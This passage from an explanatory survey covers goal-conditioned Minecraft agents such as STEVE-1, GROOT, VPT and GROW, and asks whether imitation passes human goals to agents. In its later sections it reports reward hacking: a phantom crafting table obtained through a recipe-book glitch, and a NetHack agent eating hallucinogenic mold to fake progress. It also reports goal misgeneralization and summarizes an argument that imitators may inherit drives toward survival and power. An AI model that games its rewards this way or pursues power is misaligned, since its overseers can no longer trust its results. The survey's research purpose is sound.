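Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023), in *STEVE-1*, made the goal more informative through hindsight relabeling, which picks a moment in a recording of play and treats what happened then as the goal the player was pursuing up to then. If a player is chopping a tree eight seconds into a clip, those eight seconds become an example of how to get to a tree and chop it. Nobody has to write a label, and the actions in the example always lead to the goal.

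The goals are vectors from MineCLIP, a network trained on Minecraft videos and their transcripts to give similar vectors to matching clips and sentences. Each goal is the vector for a 16-frame (0.8-second) clip that ends 15 to 200 steps in the future. The goals change several times within a training sequence, so the policy also learns to switch between goals. The researchers started from VPT and trained it on 54 million frames, about a month of play, for around $60 of computing time.

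A second, much smaller network converts the vector for a sentence into one for a video. It was trained on 2,000 clips that people had labeled and on more text-video pairs that MineCLIP had matched automatically. When Lifshitz and colleagues removed every instruction containing "dirt" or "dig" from this network's training data, the agent still dug for dirt on request. The agent's understanding of words therefore comes mostly from MineCLIP.

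### Amplifying the instruction

Even with better goals, the policy often fell back on its prior. Lifshitz and colleagues corrected this with classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation. During training, they left out the goal 10% of the time, so the network can score actions with the goal, f(o, g), or without it, f(o). During play, the agent combines the two scores:

score = (1 + λ) f(o, g) − λ f(o)

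In terms of probabilities, this means that

π_guided(a) ∝ π(a | o) · [π(a | o, g) / π(a | o)]^(1+λ)

The ratio in brackets measures how much the goal raises the probability of an action. The formula has the same form as the best policy under a KL penalty, the prior times exp(r/β), where r is the logarithm of the ratio and β is 1/(1 + λ).

Suppose that without a goal, the agent digs for dirt 10% of the time and chops wood 90% of the time, and an instruction to get dirt changes this to 20% and 80%. The odds of digging go from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25. With λ = 6, guidance raises that factor to the seventh power, about 292, and the agent digs 97% of the time. If the instruction makes no difference, the factor is 1, and guidance has no effect because 1 to any power is still 1. So guidance would not have improved the caption model's crafting if captions had no effect on it.

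The best values of λ were between 5 and 7. With guidance, STEVE-1 collected 7.5 times as much dirt and 15 times as much wood as without it. The table compares the full agent, given a suitable instruction, with earlier agents.

| Measure | Compared with VPT without instructions | Compared with caption-conditioned VPT |
|---|---|---|
| Dirt | 75 times | 3.3 times |
| Seeds | 22 times | 8.1 times |
| Wood | 4.9 times | 4.4 times |
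| Distance traveled | 4.3 times | 2.2 times |

These figures come from only 10 episodes per instruction. Each episode lasted two and a half minutes, while the caption-conditioned VPT had five-minute episodes, so the last column probably understates STEVE-1's advantage.

The wording of the instruction matters a lot. The agent collected 9.2 blocks on average with "get dirt" and 26.7 with a string of near-synonyms ("get dirt, dig hole, dig dirt" and so on). Video goals often worked better than text.

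The researchers also varied the starting weights. An agent trained from random weights on the same kind of data could collect dirt but couldn't find and chop trees. The best starting point was the VPT agent that had been trained on reward after starting from the foundation model. After further cloning, it followed instructions better than models that had the same cloning but had never trained on reward. This bears on the earlier question of whether reward destroys skills that aren't needed to get diamonds, though the result is for only one reward-trained agent.

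### Short goals and longer tasks

STEVE-1 handles one short activity at a time. When Lifshitz and colleagues asked it directly to build a tower or craft planks, it almost never succeeded. When they first asked it to gather dirt or logs, then switched to the tower or planks after a fixed number of steps, it built a tower in 50% of attempts and crafted planks in 70%. It could not obtain a diamond or build a house. Part of the reason may be that its training goals were never more than 10 seconds ahead, but allowing goals further ahead made the agent worse, perhaps because early actions then have less to do with the goal.

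It also makes a characteristic mistake, which is to reproduce part of what a clip shows but miss what a person would take to be the point, if they saw one. Given a clip of someone punching a cow, it may run to the nearest animal and punch that. A version trained on less data responded to a clip of someone looking up and punching a tree by looking up and punching the air. When a clip showed a player hitting a block without breaking it, the agent avoided breaking blocks.

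### GROOT and reference videos

A clip of less than a second can show an outcome but not how to reach it, so GROOT takes a 128-frame video, or 6.4 seconds, as its goal. Cai and colleagues trained it without text labels. An encoder network compresses a whole clip into a goal vector g, and the policy learns to predict the player's action from g and the frames up to the current moment.

Their example is a player with an axe who is standing in front of a tree. Some players chop it and others walk past. The frames so far don't show which will happen, so the most useful thing g can contain is the player's intention. The training loss is

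−Σ log π(a_t | s_1, …, s_t, g) + 0.01 · Σ KL(q(g | whole clip) ‖ p(g | clip so far))

The first term is ordinary behavioral cloning. The second compares a guess about the goal from the whole clip with a guess from only its beginning, and limits how much detail about a particular clip g can hold. GROOT collected twice as much seagrass and 1.5 times as much wood with this second term as without it, probably because its goals carried over better to unfamiliar terrain.

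GROOT scored 29.1 on the rating scale, compared with 34.2 for human players and 22.2 for early-game VPT. STEVE-1 scored 25.8 with video goals and 24.6 with text. GROOT's biggest leads were in building and using tools, while STEVE-1 was better at crafting. GROOT made a snow golem in 60% of attempts and obsidian in 50%, and it often failed by selecting the wrong item from the bar at the bottom of the screen.

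GROOT also needs guidance, but with λ at about 1.5 instead of 6.5. Cai and colleagues suspect that VPT, which STEVE-1 builds on, learned a broad mixture of behavior because it never saw goals during pretraining, and that this mixture takes stronger guidance to overcome. If so, a strong behavioral prior makes an agent both more capable and harder to instruct.

They also tested GROOT on finding diamonds, with a lot of help. The agent started on the surface with a diamond pickaxe and could see in the dark. Its first video showed someone digging down, and when the agent reached the 12th layer from the bottom, where diamonds are common, a program switched to a video of someone digging sideways. GROOT found diamonds in 4 of 25 attempts. STEVE-1 found none in 25, because it soon drifted down to the unbreakable rock at the bottom of the world and got stuck. If the two agents were equally good, there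 would be about a 5% chance that all four successes went to GROOT.

### Newer agents and a larger benchmark

Later projects have mainly changed the form in which the agent receives a goal. *GROOT-2* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) combined many unlabeled recordings with a few labeled ones, so that the agent could also take instructions in other forms, such as text. In *ROCKET-2* (2025), a person marks an object in one camera image, and the agent has to recognize and approach that object from its own viewpoint. Marking an object this way can specify one particular tree, which is hard to do in words.

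The strongest results come from vision-language models, language models that also read images. *JARVIS-VLA* (2025) trained such a model to output keyboard and mouse actions. *GROW* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) added reinforcement learning and tested its agent on MCU, a benchmark of more than 800 short tasks, such as mining a given block, smelting an item or killing a monster. The table gives average success rates.

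| Agent | Finding and mining blocks | Crafting and smelting | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT | 6.0% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| STEVE-1 | 8.0% | 3.2% | 3.9% |
| JARVIS-VLA | 30.0% | 25.1% | 18.5% |
| GROW | 59.6% | 68.4% | 49.0% |

VPT takes no instructions, so its row shows roughly how often an agent succeeds by accident. STEVE-1 does hardly any better. The gains reported for it above came from a handful of common activities with instructions tuned to the agent, whereas MCU covers far more tasks, many of them rare in the recordings that STEVE-1 learned from.

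GROW first learned to imitate 3 million recorded state-action pairs, then trained on reward for eight tasks, such as crafting a furnace and killing a skeleton. It received a reward of 1 for completing the instructed task and 0 otherwise. Wu and colleagues report that the improvement carried over to tasks outside these eight. This reward reinforces doing whatever the instruction asks rather than pursuing any particular item, so reward training can strengthen instruction-following as well as replace it.

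GROW's method of assigning credit suits short tasks. An action t steps into a successful attempt of H steps gets a reward of 0.995^(H − t), and training makes an action more likely if its reward is above the average for the group of attempts. Suppose every attempt lasts 400 steps and 60% succeed. The average is then about 0.26, and the first 130 or so actions in a successful attempt fall below it. Training would discourage those actions, although they may have been necessary preparation. In a 20-minute diamond search, it would discourage nearly everything the agent does.

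*3A-VLA* (2026) used the same benchmark after training on only about 50 hours of Minecraft play. The most recent of these agents, from *GameWAM* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), predicts upcoming video frames as well as actions. *GameWAM* reports success rates competitive with earlier agents and fewer actions per task, so GROW may no longer lead. The agent generates actions from random noise, and when it reused the same noise each time it replanned, it sometimes kept turning on the spot, which had nothing to do with the task.

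### Three places a goal can be

The agents discussed so far keep their goals in three places. STEVE-1, GROOT and GROW get the goal as an input, as does Dreamer 4 through its task prompts. The Gemini agents that killed the dragon kept their aim and next steps in text that the system stored and showed to the model again. The reward-trained VPT takes no instructions, so whatever leads it to look for wood and ore must be in its weights.

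Four interventions should have different effects in each case. The last one sets the instruction against something the agent earned reward for in training.

| Intervention | Goal in the input | Goal in stored text | Disposition in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the instruction | Falls back on its prior | Continues from its notes | Continues |
| Switch the instruction midway | Changes course | Changes once the text does | No effect |
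| Block the usual means | Depends on training | Can write a new plan | Depends on training |
| Offer a conflicting reward | Follows the instruction | Follows the text | Goes for the reward |

Researchers have mostly withheld the instruction from the start of an episode instead of withdrawing it midway. Instruct-to-Act's controller kept most of its score without a planner, which is consistent with a disposition in the weights. For STEVE-1, the comparison without an instruction used VPT instead of STEVE-1 itself. The file-memory agent did much worse without its files, but those files held its knowledge of the world as well as its plan, and the prompt still contained the goal.

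Switching goals midway is best tested in agents whose goal is part of the input. In the tower experiment, STEVE-1 collected dirt until the goal switched, then gained height as it used up the blocks. GROOT also changed from digging down to digging sideways. The dragon run and the file-memory experiments kept the same overall objective throughout, so they don't show how quickly those agents would drop one plan for another.

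**Blocking the usual means** tests whether an agent has a goal at all or only a routine, whereas the other interventions help locate a goal. The STEVE-1 experiments don't deliberately test this. The closest observation is that the agent does something similar when its target isn't available, such as punching a different animal. The language-model agents found new methods, as in the dragon fight, but they came across those obstacles in ordinary play. In a proper test, the experimenters would choose the obstacle and count how often the agent gets around it.

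The existing evidence covers only conflicts between an instruction and habits learned by imitation. In the crafting test, the caption-conditioned VPT often made a stone pickaxe when told to make a wooden one. STEVE-1 did better, because when its instruction had nothing to do with wood, it gathered less wood than VPT did without any instruction, so the instruction suppressed the habit. One could test whether instructions also suppress habits learned through reward by telling the version of STEVE-1 that started from reward-trained weights to collect dirt next to a tree, and counting how many logs it collects compared with the version that started from the foundation model.

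### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a number for how well a goal explains an agent's choices. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. The goal is a function U that gives a value to each outcome. For a single choice, an agent pursuing U with a skill level β would pick action a with probability

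π_β(a | s) ∝ exp(β · E[U | a, s])

At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it nearly always takes the best action. This is again the formula from the theory of KL penalties, with 1/β in place of β and a uniform prior. The measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, compares this model's predictions with random guessing among n actions, at whichever β predicts the agent best:

MEG = max over β of E[ log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n) ]

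For a series of choices, the terms add up.

Suppose an agent stands between a tree and a patch of dirt. It is told to get either wood or dirt, with equal probability, and it gets the requested item 80% of the time. We test the goal "get the requested item", with U = 1 for success and −1 for failure. With the best-fitting β, 0.69, the model also succeeds 80% of the time. On average, the log probability it assigns to the agent's choices is 0.8 · ln 0.8 + 0.2 · ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, and the score is the difference, 0.19. An agent that always obeys scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

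| Agent | Score for "get the item in the instruction" | Score for "get wood" |
|---|---|---|
| Always obeys | 0.69 | 0 |
| Obeys 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 |
| Always takes wood | 0 | 0.69 |

The zeros in the last column show why MacDermott and colleagues recommend including the instruction among the variables that the goal depends on. Someone who looked only at the items collected would conclude that the perfectly obedient agent had no goal.

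The scores also depend on which situations the experimenter observes. If every instruction asked for wood, the first and last agents would behave identically and both would score 0.69 for both goals, so the experimenter must switch the instruction to tell them apart. The measure also doesn't distinguish pursuing a goal from avoiding it, so an agent that always took the item it was not asked for would score 0.69 as well. A goal that is easy to satisfy gives a lower score, because succeeding at it is weak evidence of trying. Any agent that always responds the same way to a given situation gets the maximum score for the "goal" of performing its own actions, so the scores depend heavily on the choice of outcome variables.

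The measure also cannot easily separate means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's choices can affect a later outcome only through some earlier state, the agent scores at least as high for goals about that state as for goals about the outcome. An agent that wants a diamond in 20 minutes will therefore score at least as high for goals about the state of the game at 10 minutes as for goals about the diamond, even if it values no milestone for its own sake.

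The measure was tested on a grid of 4 by 10 squares. Computing it requires running other policies in the environment, so recordings alone are not enough. In Minecraft, one would also have to work out how players of every skill level would pursue each candidate goal, which for diamonds is harder than building the agent.

### Is following different in kind from having?

One can argue that following a goal and having one differ only in where the goal is stored. If STEVE-1's input g is permanently fixed to the vector for chopping trees, it becomes an ordinary policy with no instruction input, and it behaves exactly as STEVE-1 does when someone keeps asking for wood. Dennett's criterion gives no reason to ascribe a goal to only one of them, and both get the same score on the measure.

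The opposing argument starts from what MacDermott and colleagues call the standard theory of agency, which defines agency as the capacity for action that can be explained by mental states such as goals. On this view, the goal has to be the agent's own. If someone withdraws STEVE-1's instruction, nothing in the agent keeps it working on the task, so the goal belonged to the person who gave the instruction. A reward-trained agent keeps working without an instruction. But an instruction-following agent would also keep working if its instruction were permanently fixed, and it seems odd that fixing one input could change an agent from following a goal to having one.

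A better argument for a difference in kind is that an instruction can specify how to behave without specifying an outcome. GROOT's videos showed it how to dig, but the experimenters made the connection between digging this way and finding diamonds. Reward training doesn't guarantee an agent that pursues outcomes either, since the reward-trained VPT looked for trees wherever Cai and colleagues placed it. So behaving in a specified way does differ from pursuing an outcome, but this difference doesn't match the division between goals in the input and goals in the weights.

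To find out which kind an agent has, one could adapt the experiment with the rat and the moved water by asking STEVE-1 for wood in a place with no trees but with logs in a nearby chest. An agent that only imitates chopping would punch whatever was closest, while one trying to get wood would open the chest, even if the player recordings rarely showed anyone doing this.

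## Whether imitation passes on human goals or only human action patterns

STEVE-1 and GROOT get their goals from whoever writes the instruction or picks the video. VPT's foundation model gets no instruction, yet it chops trees, makes planks and hunts animals, much as the people in its training videos did. Those people usually had a reason, such as building a house or finding diamonds. Behavioral cloning trains a network only to match their actions, and researchers disagree about whether the network also learns something like their reasons.

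### Why prediction should require the player's aim

Baker and colleagues assume that it does, at least in part. They write that a cloned policy "must learn to infer intent and the distribution over future behaviors" from past frames alone. The argument rests on the training loss. What a player does next depends on the situation o and on the player's aim g, so the best possible prediction of the action a is

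p(a | o) = Σ_g p(g | o) · p(a | o, g)

where p(g | o) is the probability that the player has aim g, judging by the play so far. A network with a better estimate of g makes better predictions. Training favors better predictions, so the network should come to estimate g even though nobody labels the players' aims.

A network's action predictions seem to follow what the player is currently doing. *Open-World Skill Discovery from Unsegmented Demonstrations* (2025) uses this to cut long recordings into skills. A network predicts each action from the frames before it, and when its error jumps, the software marks a boundary, clears the network's memory and starts again. The method assumes that people stick to one skill for a while, act predictably within it, and begin the next skill with an action that would have been unlikely under the old one. Under these assumptions, the error provably rises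 at the switch.

But a skill in this sense is an activity, and people can do the same activity for different reasons. *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (2026) gives a Minecraft example. In first-person view, walking toward wood looks the same as walking toward stone, though the player's goal is different.

### Why local cues go a long way

The formula also shows how a network can predict well without estimating g. If players with different goals would all do the same thing next, g drops out of the sum, as it does in most frames. A player holding down the attack button in front of a tree will almost certainly still be holding it a twentieth of a second later, whatever the wood is for.

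Researchers call an extreme form of this the copycat problem. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) reports tests in which a network could nearly maximize its training objective by repeating the expert's previous action. One cloned agent, controlling a simulated two-legged walker, kept repeating its last right-knee action instead of bending the knee, and the walker fell over. To confirm that the clones had this problem, the researchers measured how well past actions alone predicted the next one. In each case, the clone's actions were more predictable than the expert's.

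*Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) gives a more familiar example. A human driver brakes on seeing a pedestrian, but a cloned driver whose last few actions were all "go forward" tends to brake late or not at all. The paper distinguishes this from overfitting, since the shortcut from recent history to the next action is a real pattern in the human driver's behavior. Hiding the past actions doesn't remove the shortcut. According to *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021), networks commonly infer those actions from successive frames, and many studies have found that cloned policies did worse when they could see earlier frames than when they saw only the current one.

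VPT also learns from successive frames, and its early versions were idle far more often than people. A network that had learned to follow idleness with more idleness would behave this way, but Baker and colleagues found another cause. Some of their networks chose each key independently. Suppose that at some moment half of all players move forward and attack, while the other half move left and drop an item. The best such a network can do is press each of the four keys half of the time. Players use only two of the 16 possible combinations, so seven times out of eight the agent does something no player would do, including one time in 16 when it does nothing. A network of this kind was idle far more often than one that chose most keys jointly, even though the researchers had removed every idle frame from the training data.

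### Two kinds of player and a six-second memory

An imitator can blend two players' aims over time as well as within a single frame, and blending over time depends heavily on its memory. VPT's input covers the last 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds of play. A little information lasts longer because the network reuses its earlier computations. *Interpretability in Action*, by Karolis Jucys and colleagues, measured how much by showing the agent the inventory screen for a single frame. After that frame had left the 128-frame window, it changed the agent's action probabilities by about 0.1%.

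Suppose that half of the training videos come from miners and half from builders. About every 30 seconds, each player chooses to dig down or work on the surface. Miners choose to dig 90% of the time and builders 10%. Between these choices, everyone walks around, and nothing on the screen shows whether a player is a miner or a builder.

An imitator with unlimited memory would soon settle on one kind of game. After it has dug five times in a row, the odds that it is continuing a miner's game are 9^5, or 59,049 to 1. If it then spends one turn on the surface, the odds fall to 6,561 to 1, so it still goes back to digging about 90% of the time. It behaves like a person returning to a task after a distraction.

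An imitator that remembers 6.4 seconds has lost all evidence of its earlier choices by the time it makes the next one, so it digs half the time. Over ten choices, 93% of the people would make the same choice at least eight times, but this imitator would do so in only 11% of its games. A person might make any one of its choices, but the whole sequence looks like that of someone who keeps changing their mind.

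The game world partly makes up for this because it records what the agent has done. If the agent can see whether its last choice left it underground or on the surface, it can use that as evidence. The best prediction is then that it will repeat the choice 82% of the time (0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1), so it now switches once every five or six choices on average. When it switches from mining to the surface, it carries on as a builder, whereas a human miner who comes up for food goes back down.

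In the same example, training does little to correct the problem. Knowing which kind of player it is continuing would reduce the network's loss by at most 0.37 nats per choice. With one choice every 600 frames, that comes to at most 0.0006 nats per frame, which is probably very small next to what the network can gain by predicting mouse movements better. So prediction does in principle require inferring intent, but mostly for aims that change what the player presses in the next moment, because aims that matter only once or twice a minute contribute almost nothing to the loss.

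This drift may be one reason the foundation model made so few crafting tables, though its trouble with menus might also explain that. Dreamer 4, which also has a short memory, offers better evidence. Its cloned agent made stone pickaxes more than twice as often when the researchers told it which task it was on. The agent could evidently do the steps, but did them much more reliably when given the current one. A direct test would be to give a cloned agent control partway through recordings of miners and builders standing in similar places, and measure how long it continues each player's project.

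### What the trained network attends to

Training on reward should reduce the drift, because it favors one project over the others. Jucys and colleagues examined the reward-trained version of VPT, which takes three to ten minutes to make a diamond pickaxe when it succeeds. They wanted to know how it keeps track of such a long task with so little memory, and compared it to Clive Wearing, a musician with amnesia whose memory lasted about seven seconds but who could still play long piano pieces.

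VPT's network has 64 attention heads, components that each assign a weight to every frame in memory. Jucys and colleagues recorded these weights over the first 1,000 frames of an episode, from chopping a tree to making a stone pickaxe, and took the highest weight any head gave each frame. The last three or four frames always had high weights, as did a few older ones, such as the moment a block of dirt or stone broke or the pop-up message after the agent made a stone pickaxe. The researchers speculate that the recent frames show what the agent is doing now and the older ones let it identify which stage of the task it has reached.

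In one experiment, they erased the agent's memory at every step, so that it saw only the current frame. It barely managed to reach a tree and chop one log, and it never crafted anything. In another, they replaced 128 frames with plain red while the agent was chopping a tree. Within a few frames of the game's return, it was again almost certain to attack, although its camera movements took much longer to recover. So the agent can chop a tree using little more than the current frame, but it needs its few seconds of memory to craft. Neither result requires it to remember an aim for minutes. It may instead work out what to do next from the items it carries and the hole it is standing in, as in the example with the miners and builders.

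They also gave the agent enough logs for a crafting table at the start of an episode. On the first try, it opened its inventory, picked up the logs, dropped them and went off to find a tree. This looks like a fixed routine, and it fits the impression of Cai and colleagues that the agent always looks for trees first. But when Jucys and colleagues tried to film it, they needed over 500 episodes to see it again. In most of the others, the agent made planks from the logs and went on with the task. That is the better evidence, and it suggests that the agent's opening depends on what it has. (In a third test, the agent stood in front of a tree and a block of diamond ore with an iron pickaxe in hand. It went for the tree the first time and the ore the second, and two tries don't tell us much.)

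### The villager under the leaves

The best-known finding of this study is that the agent sometimes mistakes a villager for a tree trunk. Villagers are computer-controlled characters, and some wear brown clothes. Jucys and colleagues knew that image networks often recognize objects by incidental features, so they looked for something that the agent would confuse with a trunk. In ordinary villages, the agent sometimes attacked villagers who stood under leaves, but it stopped attacking when they ran away. The researchers then penned a villager in with four invisible blocks and put leaves and logs above its head. In roughly 30% of episodes, the agent punched the villager to death, which takes about 20 punches.

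Jucys and colleagues classify this as goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a standard example, a video-game agent that earned its reward by collecting a coin at the end of each level. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The villager case seems different to me. An agent that attacks a villager because it mistakes the villager for a tree may have the right goal, getting wood, but see badly. The case for a wrong goal would be clearer if the agent preferred the villager to a real tree, and the evidence doesn't show that. In one recorded episode, it punched the villager for a few seconds and then chopped the real logs.

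The network could partly tell the villager from a tree. In front of a tree, its probability of attacking is often above 99.99%. When Jucys and colleagues blocked every attack with a probability below 99%, the agent left the villager alone. It still chopped a tree and made a wooden pickaxe, but then it got stuck trying to dig through grass, so the fix also removed most of its ability to do its task.

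This case is limited evidence about imitation. The reward list gives rewards for items and has no penalty for killing a villager, so reward training gave the agent no reason to be careful. People who trade with villagers do have a reason, and either cloning never passed it on to the agent or reward training removed it. Testing the foundation model in the same pen would help to decide between these explanations. The study covers a single trained network, and Jucys and colleagues note that a copy trained from different random weights might treat the villager differently. They also briefly tried STEVE-1 and easily got it to chop at village houses.

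### A crafting table that nobody could use

The other well-known mistake came from the reward. Dharna and colleagues published the VPT researchers' account of it in August 2026, four years after the original paper. Minecraft has a recipe book, where clicking on an item lays out its ingredients. If the player clicks and then closes the inventory before the ingredients appear, the game can show the finished item in the inventory even though the player hasn't made it. The item uses no ingredients and does nothing. The game doesn't count it as crafted, but the reward function checked whether the agent had obtained the item, so it rewarded the agent.

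An agent that started from the foundation model learned to collect the reward for a crafting table this way. It then had no table to place, so it couldn't make a wooden pickaxe. The reward list also pays for only one table per episode, so making a real table afterward would presumably have earned the agent nothing further in itself. The researchers believe this behavior is the main reason training from the foundation model failed to get even the prerequisites for a pickaxe.

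That account doesn't fit the published results. In the original paper, the agent that started from the foundation model got as far as iron ore, which requires a stone pickaxe and therefore a real crafting table. Perhaps the account describes an earlier run, or the pickaxe was the iron one. The published agent also obtained furnaces but never smelted anything. A furnace is another item that one can select in the recipe book, so if the researchers counted items the way the reward function did, some of those furnaces may have been phantoms, which can't smelt iron. This is a guess, but the recordings of those episodes, if they still exist, could show whether it is right.

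The researchers avoided the problem by starting from the early-game model, and they report no change to the reward. They explain that this model was more likely to gather materials and craft in the normal way because it had additional training on the opening minutes of play, when people do this all the time. Once the agent often made real tables, it also got the rewards for the tools and ores that depend on them. If it came across the trick again, it would gain one quick reward and lose the later ones.

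This agrees well with the earlier theory. A real table and a phantom one earn the same immediate reward, so reward training keeps the prior's odds between them until later rewards favor the real one. Both agents trained on the same reward, and the prior determined which way of earning it they found first.

In the failed run, the agent's goal fairly clearly came from the reward. The agent probably learned to use the recipe book from people, since players use it constantly, but the reward led it to pursue a crafting table that it couldn't put down, which no player wants. Human data may even have made this exploit easier to find, because an agent pressing random keys would seldom get as far as clicking on a recipe.

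Dharna and colleagues describe a similar case in NetHack, where an agent had to reach a character called the Oracle and explored with help from a language model's judgments of what counts as progress. The agent learned to eat a yellow mold that causes hallucinations, which make every monster on the screen change appearance at random. It got its reward when a monster next to it happened to look like the Oracle. Earlier agents without the language model's help had never found this trick.

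### Sutton's view that imitation supplies no goal

Richard Sutton, who helped invent many of the main techniques of reinforcement learning, doubts that imitation can give a system goals. He argued this in a 2025 interview about language models with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (transcript in Patel, *Richard Sutton*). An imitator learns from examples of the form "here's a situation, and here's what a person did". Nothing in those examples makes one action better than another, except that somebody took it. Sutton considers intelligence the ability to achieve goals, and says that without goals "you're just a behaving system."

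Patel suggested that a language model does have a goal, which is to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Sutton replied that a goal has to concern the world, and that predicting a token doesn't change anything in it. He also denied that imitation provides a useful prior for later learning. He argued that a prior is an initial belief about what is true or right, so it needs a standard to be judged against. Reinforcement learning has one, because the right action is the one that leads to reward. When Patel pointed to models that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton agreed that a system can be given the goal of finding a proof, but he thought that mathematics is closer to planning than to learning how the physical world behaves.

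The foundation model fits Sutton's description quite well. Left alone, it does a bit of everything, and its training never compared the outcomes of its actions. A cloned Minecraft player does change its world, unlike the token predictor in his example, but its training loss would be the same whether or not the tree came down. He would also expect the phantom table, because the agent had a goal only once somebody defined a reward, and it then pursued exactly what that definition rewarded.

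Dreamer 4's cloned agents are harder for him to explain. The best of them made iron pickaxes in 17% of episodes before any reinforcement learning. But the researchers helped by training the policy only on clips that ended in a completed task, which already involves a judgment about which outcomes count, and by giving the agent its tasks in order. VPT's early-game model, the purest imitator in the comparison, made no wooden pickaxes in 1,000 episodes.

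In the interview, Sutton accepts that people can provide prior knowledge as long as it can be checked against reward. VPT's second stage does this, so his remark about priors need not conflict with VPT, where reward training made almost no progress without human play to start from. He disputes that starting from imitation is the best approach in the long run, because he thinks methods that build in human knowledge do well at first and then lose to methods that learn from their own experience. The Minecraft results don't settle this. With mouse and keyboard, VPT needed the human prior, while DreamerV3 managed without human recordings in a simplified version of the game.

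Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he estimates that language models are about a quarter of intelligence and calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". The VPT run that stalled without a KL penalty would be a good test of that second claim.

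### Bengio's view that imitators inherit human drives

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues fear nearly the opposite. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, they argue that a system trained only to imitate people can end up pursuing human goals, including bad ones. Their argument, again about language models, is that people write text for reasons, so a model that predicts text well has to predict how people with particular goals would continue. The model learns from all kinds of writers, and its prompt brings out one kind of person, or persona. If that persona would have a certain goal, the model may produce text that serves it, even if nobody mentioned the goal.

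They worry most about two goals, staying in existence and gaining power. Many people have these goals to some degree because they make almost any other goal easier to achieve. They also don't think that imitating people would keep a system at a human level, since a model learns from nearly everyone who writes, and it can use tools, run fast and work alongside copies of itself. They would prefer a system that estimates the probability of answers to questions and has no goals of its own.

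VPT provides a small test of the first steps, since its foundation model learned from a large and mixed group of people with no reward. Baker and colleagues report that the model hunts, eats, and kills the zombies that appear at night, which are some of the ways human players stay alive. Behavior that serves survival can therefore pass from people to an imitator by cloning alone, which is part of what Bengio and colleagues claim.

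But a drive is more than a set of helpful actions. A hungry person eats more than a full one and goes out of their way to find food. One could test whether the foundation model does the same by changing its hunger bar, leaving the rest of the screen alone, and checking whether it eats more and looks for animals that are not in view. If it eats whenever there is food in its hand, the action has passed on without the drive. The published results don't include such a test, but they do give a hint that these habits are weak once reward takes over. Human players place torches to see better and to keep monsters from appearing, while the reward-trained agent rarely places them, even though it earns points for having them.

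The argument about personas depends on memory. A model can act out a person's long-term goal only if it keeps track of whose behavior it is continuing, and VPT's memory covers only 6.4 seconds. It can act as a miner only while its surroundings look like a miner's. A language model can reread thousands of words of its own earlier output, so it has far more evidence about whom it is imitating and can stay consistent for much longer. The worry of Bengio and colleagues is therefore better founded for language models than a study of VPT would suggest. In the two-player example, both imitators learn from the same recordings, but the one with unlimited memory returns to its project after an interruption while the other drifts.

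## Whether lessons from Minecraft hold in other 3D worlds

The evidence so far comes from Minecraft, which people have filmed and written about on an unusually large scale. Most other 3D worlds give agents much less to imitate or read about. To find out how much of a prior carries over from other games, researchers have trained agents on several games at once and then tested them in one they had never played.

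### SIMA and the held-out game

*Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) describes SIMA, a Google DeepMind agent that learned by behavioral cloning in more than ten 3D environments. Some were commercial games, such as the survival game Valheim and the space game No Man's Sky, and others were simpler worlds built for research. The agent receives the screen image and a written instruction and outputs keyboard and mouse actions, so the same interface works in any game. In some recordings, players described their own play afterward. In others, one person gave instructions while another played, so the instruction came before the action. Most instructions take less than about 10 seconds to carry out.

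The researchers evaluated SIMA in seven of the environments. For each one, they also trained a specialist on that environment alone and another agent on all the environments except that one. SIMA, which trained on nearly everything, beat the specialists by 67% on average, so recordings of other games helped even when the agent also had recordings of the game it was tested on. The agents that had never learned to act in a game almost always did better in it than an agent with no language input, and sometimes did as well as the specialist.

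In some of these tests, the held-out game was not entirely new to the agent, because its vision networks had already trained on images from that game. The exception is Goat Simulator 3, in which the player is a goat that causes havoc in a town. The agent with no experience of that game did about as well as the specialist. But the specialist was probably easy to match, because the researchers had relatively little data for the game. They also trained each comparison agent only once.

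The specialists did well on interactions specific to their game but worse on common skills. The newcomers, however, could go down a hill or grab an object of a given color, partly because most games use the left mouse button to pick things up.

SIMA was still a weak player in absolute terms. On a set of tasks in No Man's Sky, it succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 60% for experienced players under the same strict judging. A version without language input, which had only the habits it learned from people, succeeded 11% of the time. In the same research, an agent's accuracy at predicting human actions was a poor guide to how well it played, except for the most basic skills. This fits the earlier point that a player's longer-term aims contribute very little to the cloning loss.

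### What each stage of SIMA 2's training added

In *SIMA 2*, Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues (2025) replaced most of this network with Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast version of Google's language model that also reads images. The model writes its actions as text, which a program converts into key presses and mouse movements. The model can also write out its reasoning and talk to the user.

Training had two main stages after Gemini's own pretraining. In the first, the model learned to imitate people in seven commercial games and three research worlds. It also learned from a smaller set of examples in which Gemini Pro, a larger model, had added reasoning and dialogue to successful human play. The second stage was reinforcement learning in only those ten worlds. The agent earned reward when programs confirmed that it had completed an instruction or correctly answered a question about its surroundings.

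Before the gameplay training, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded in 3.2% of the automatically scored tasks in those worlds and Gemini Pro in 7.0%, although the researchers had worked hard on the prompts. The finished agent had about twice SIMA's success rate and came close to experienced players. Almost all of its ability to act therefore came from the gameplay training. The main game results are for the finished agent only, so we can't tell how much of that ability came from imitation and how much from reward.

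The researchers did test the two stages separately for forgetting. The table gives the change in score relative to the original Gemini model.
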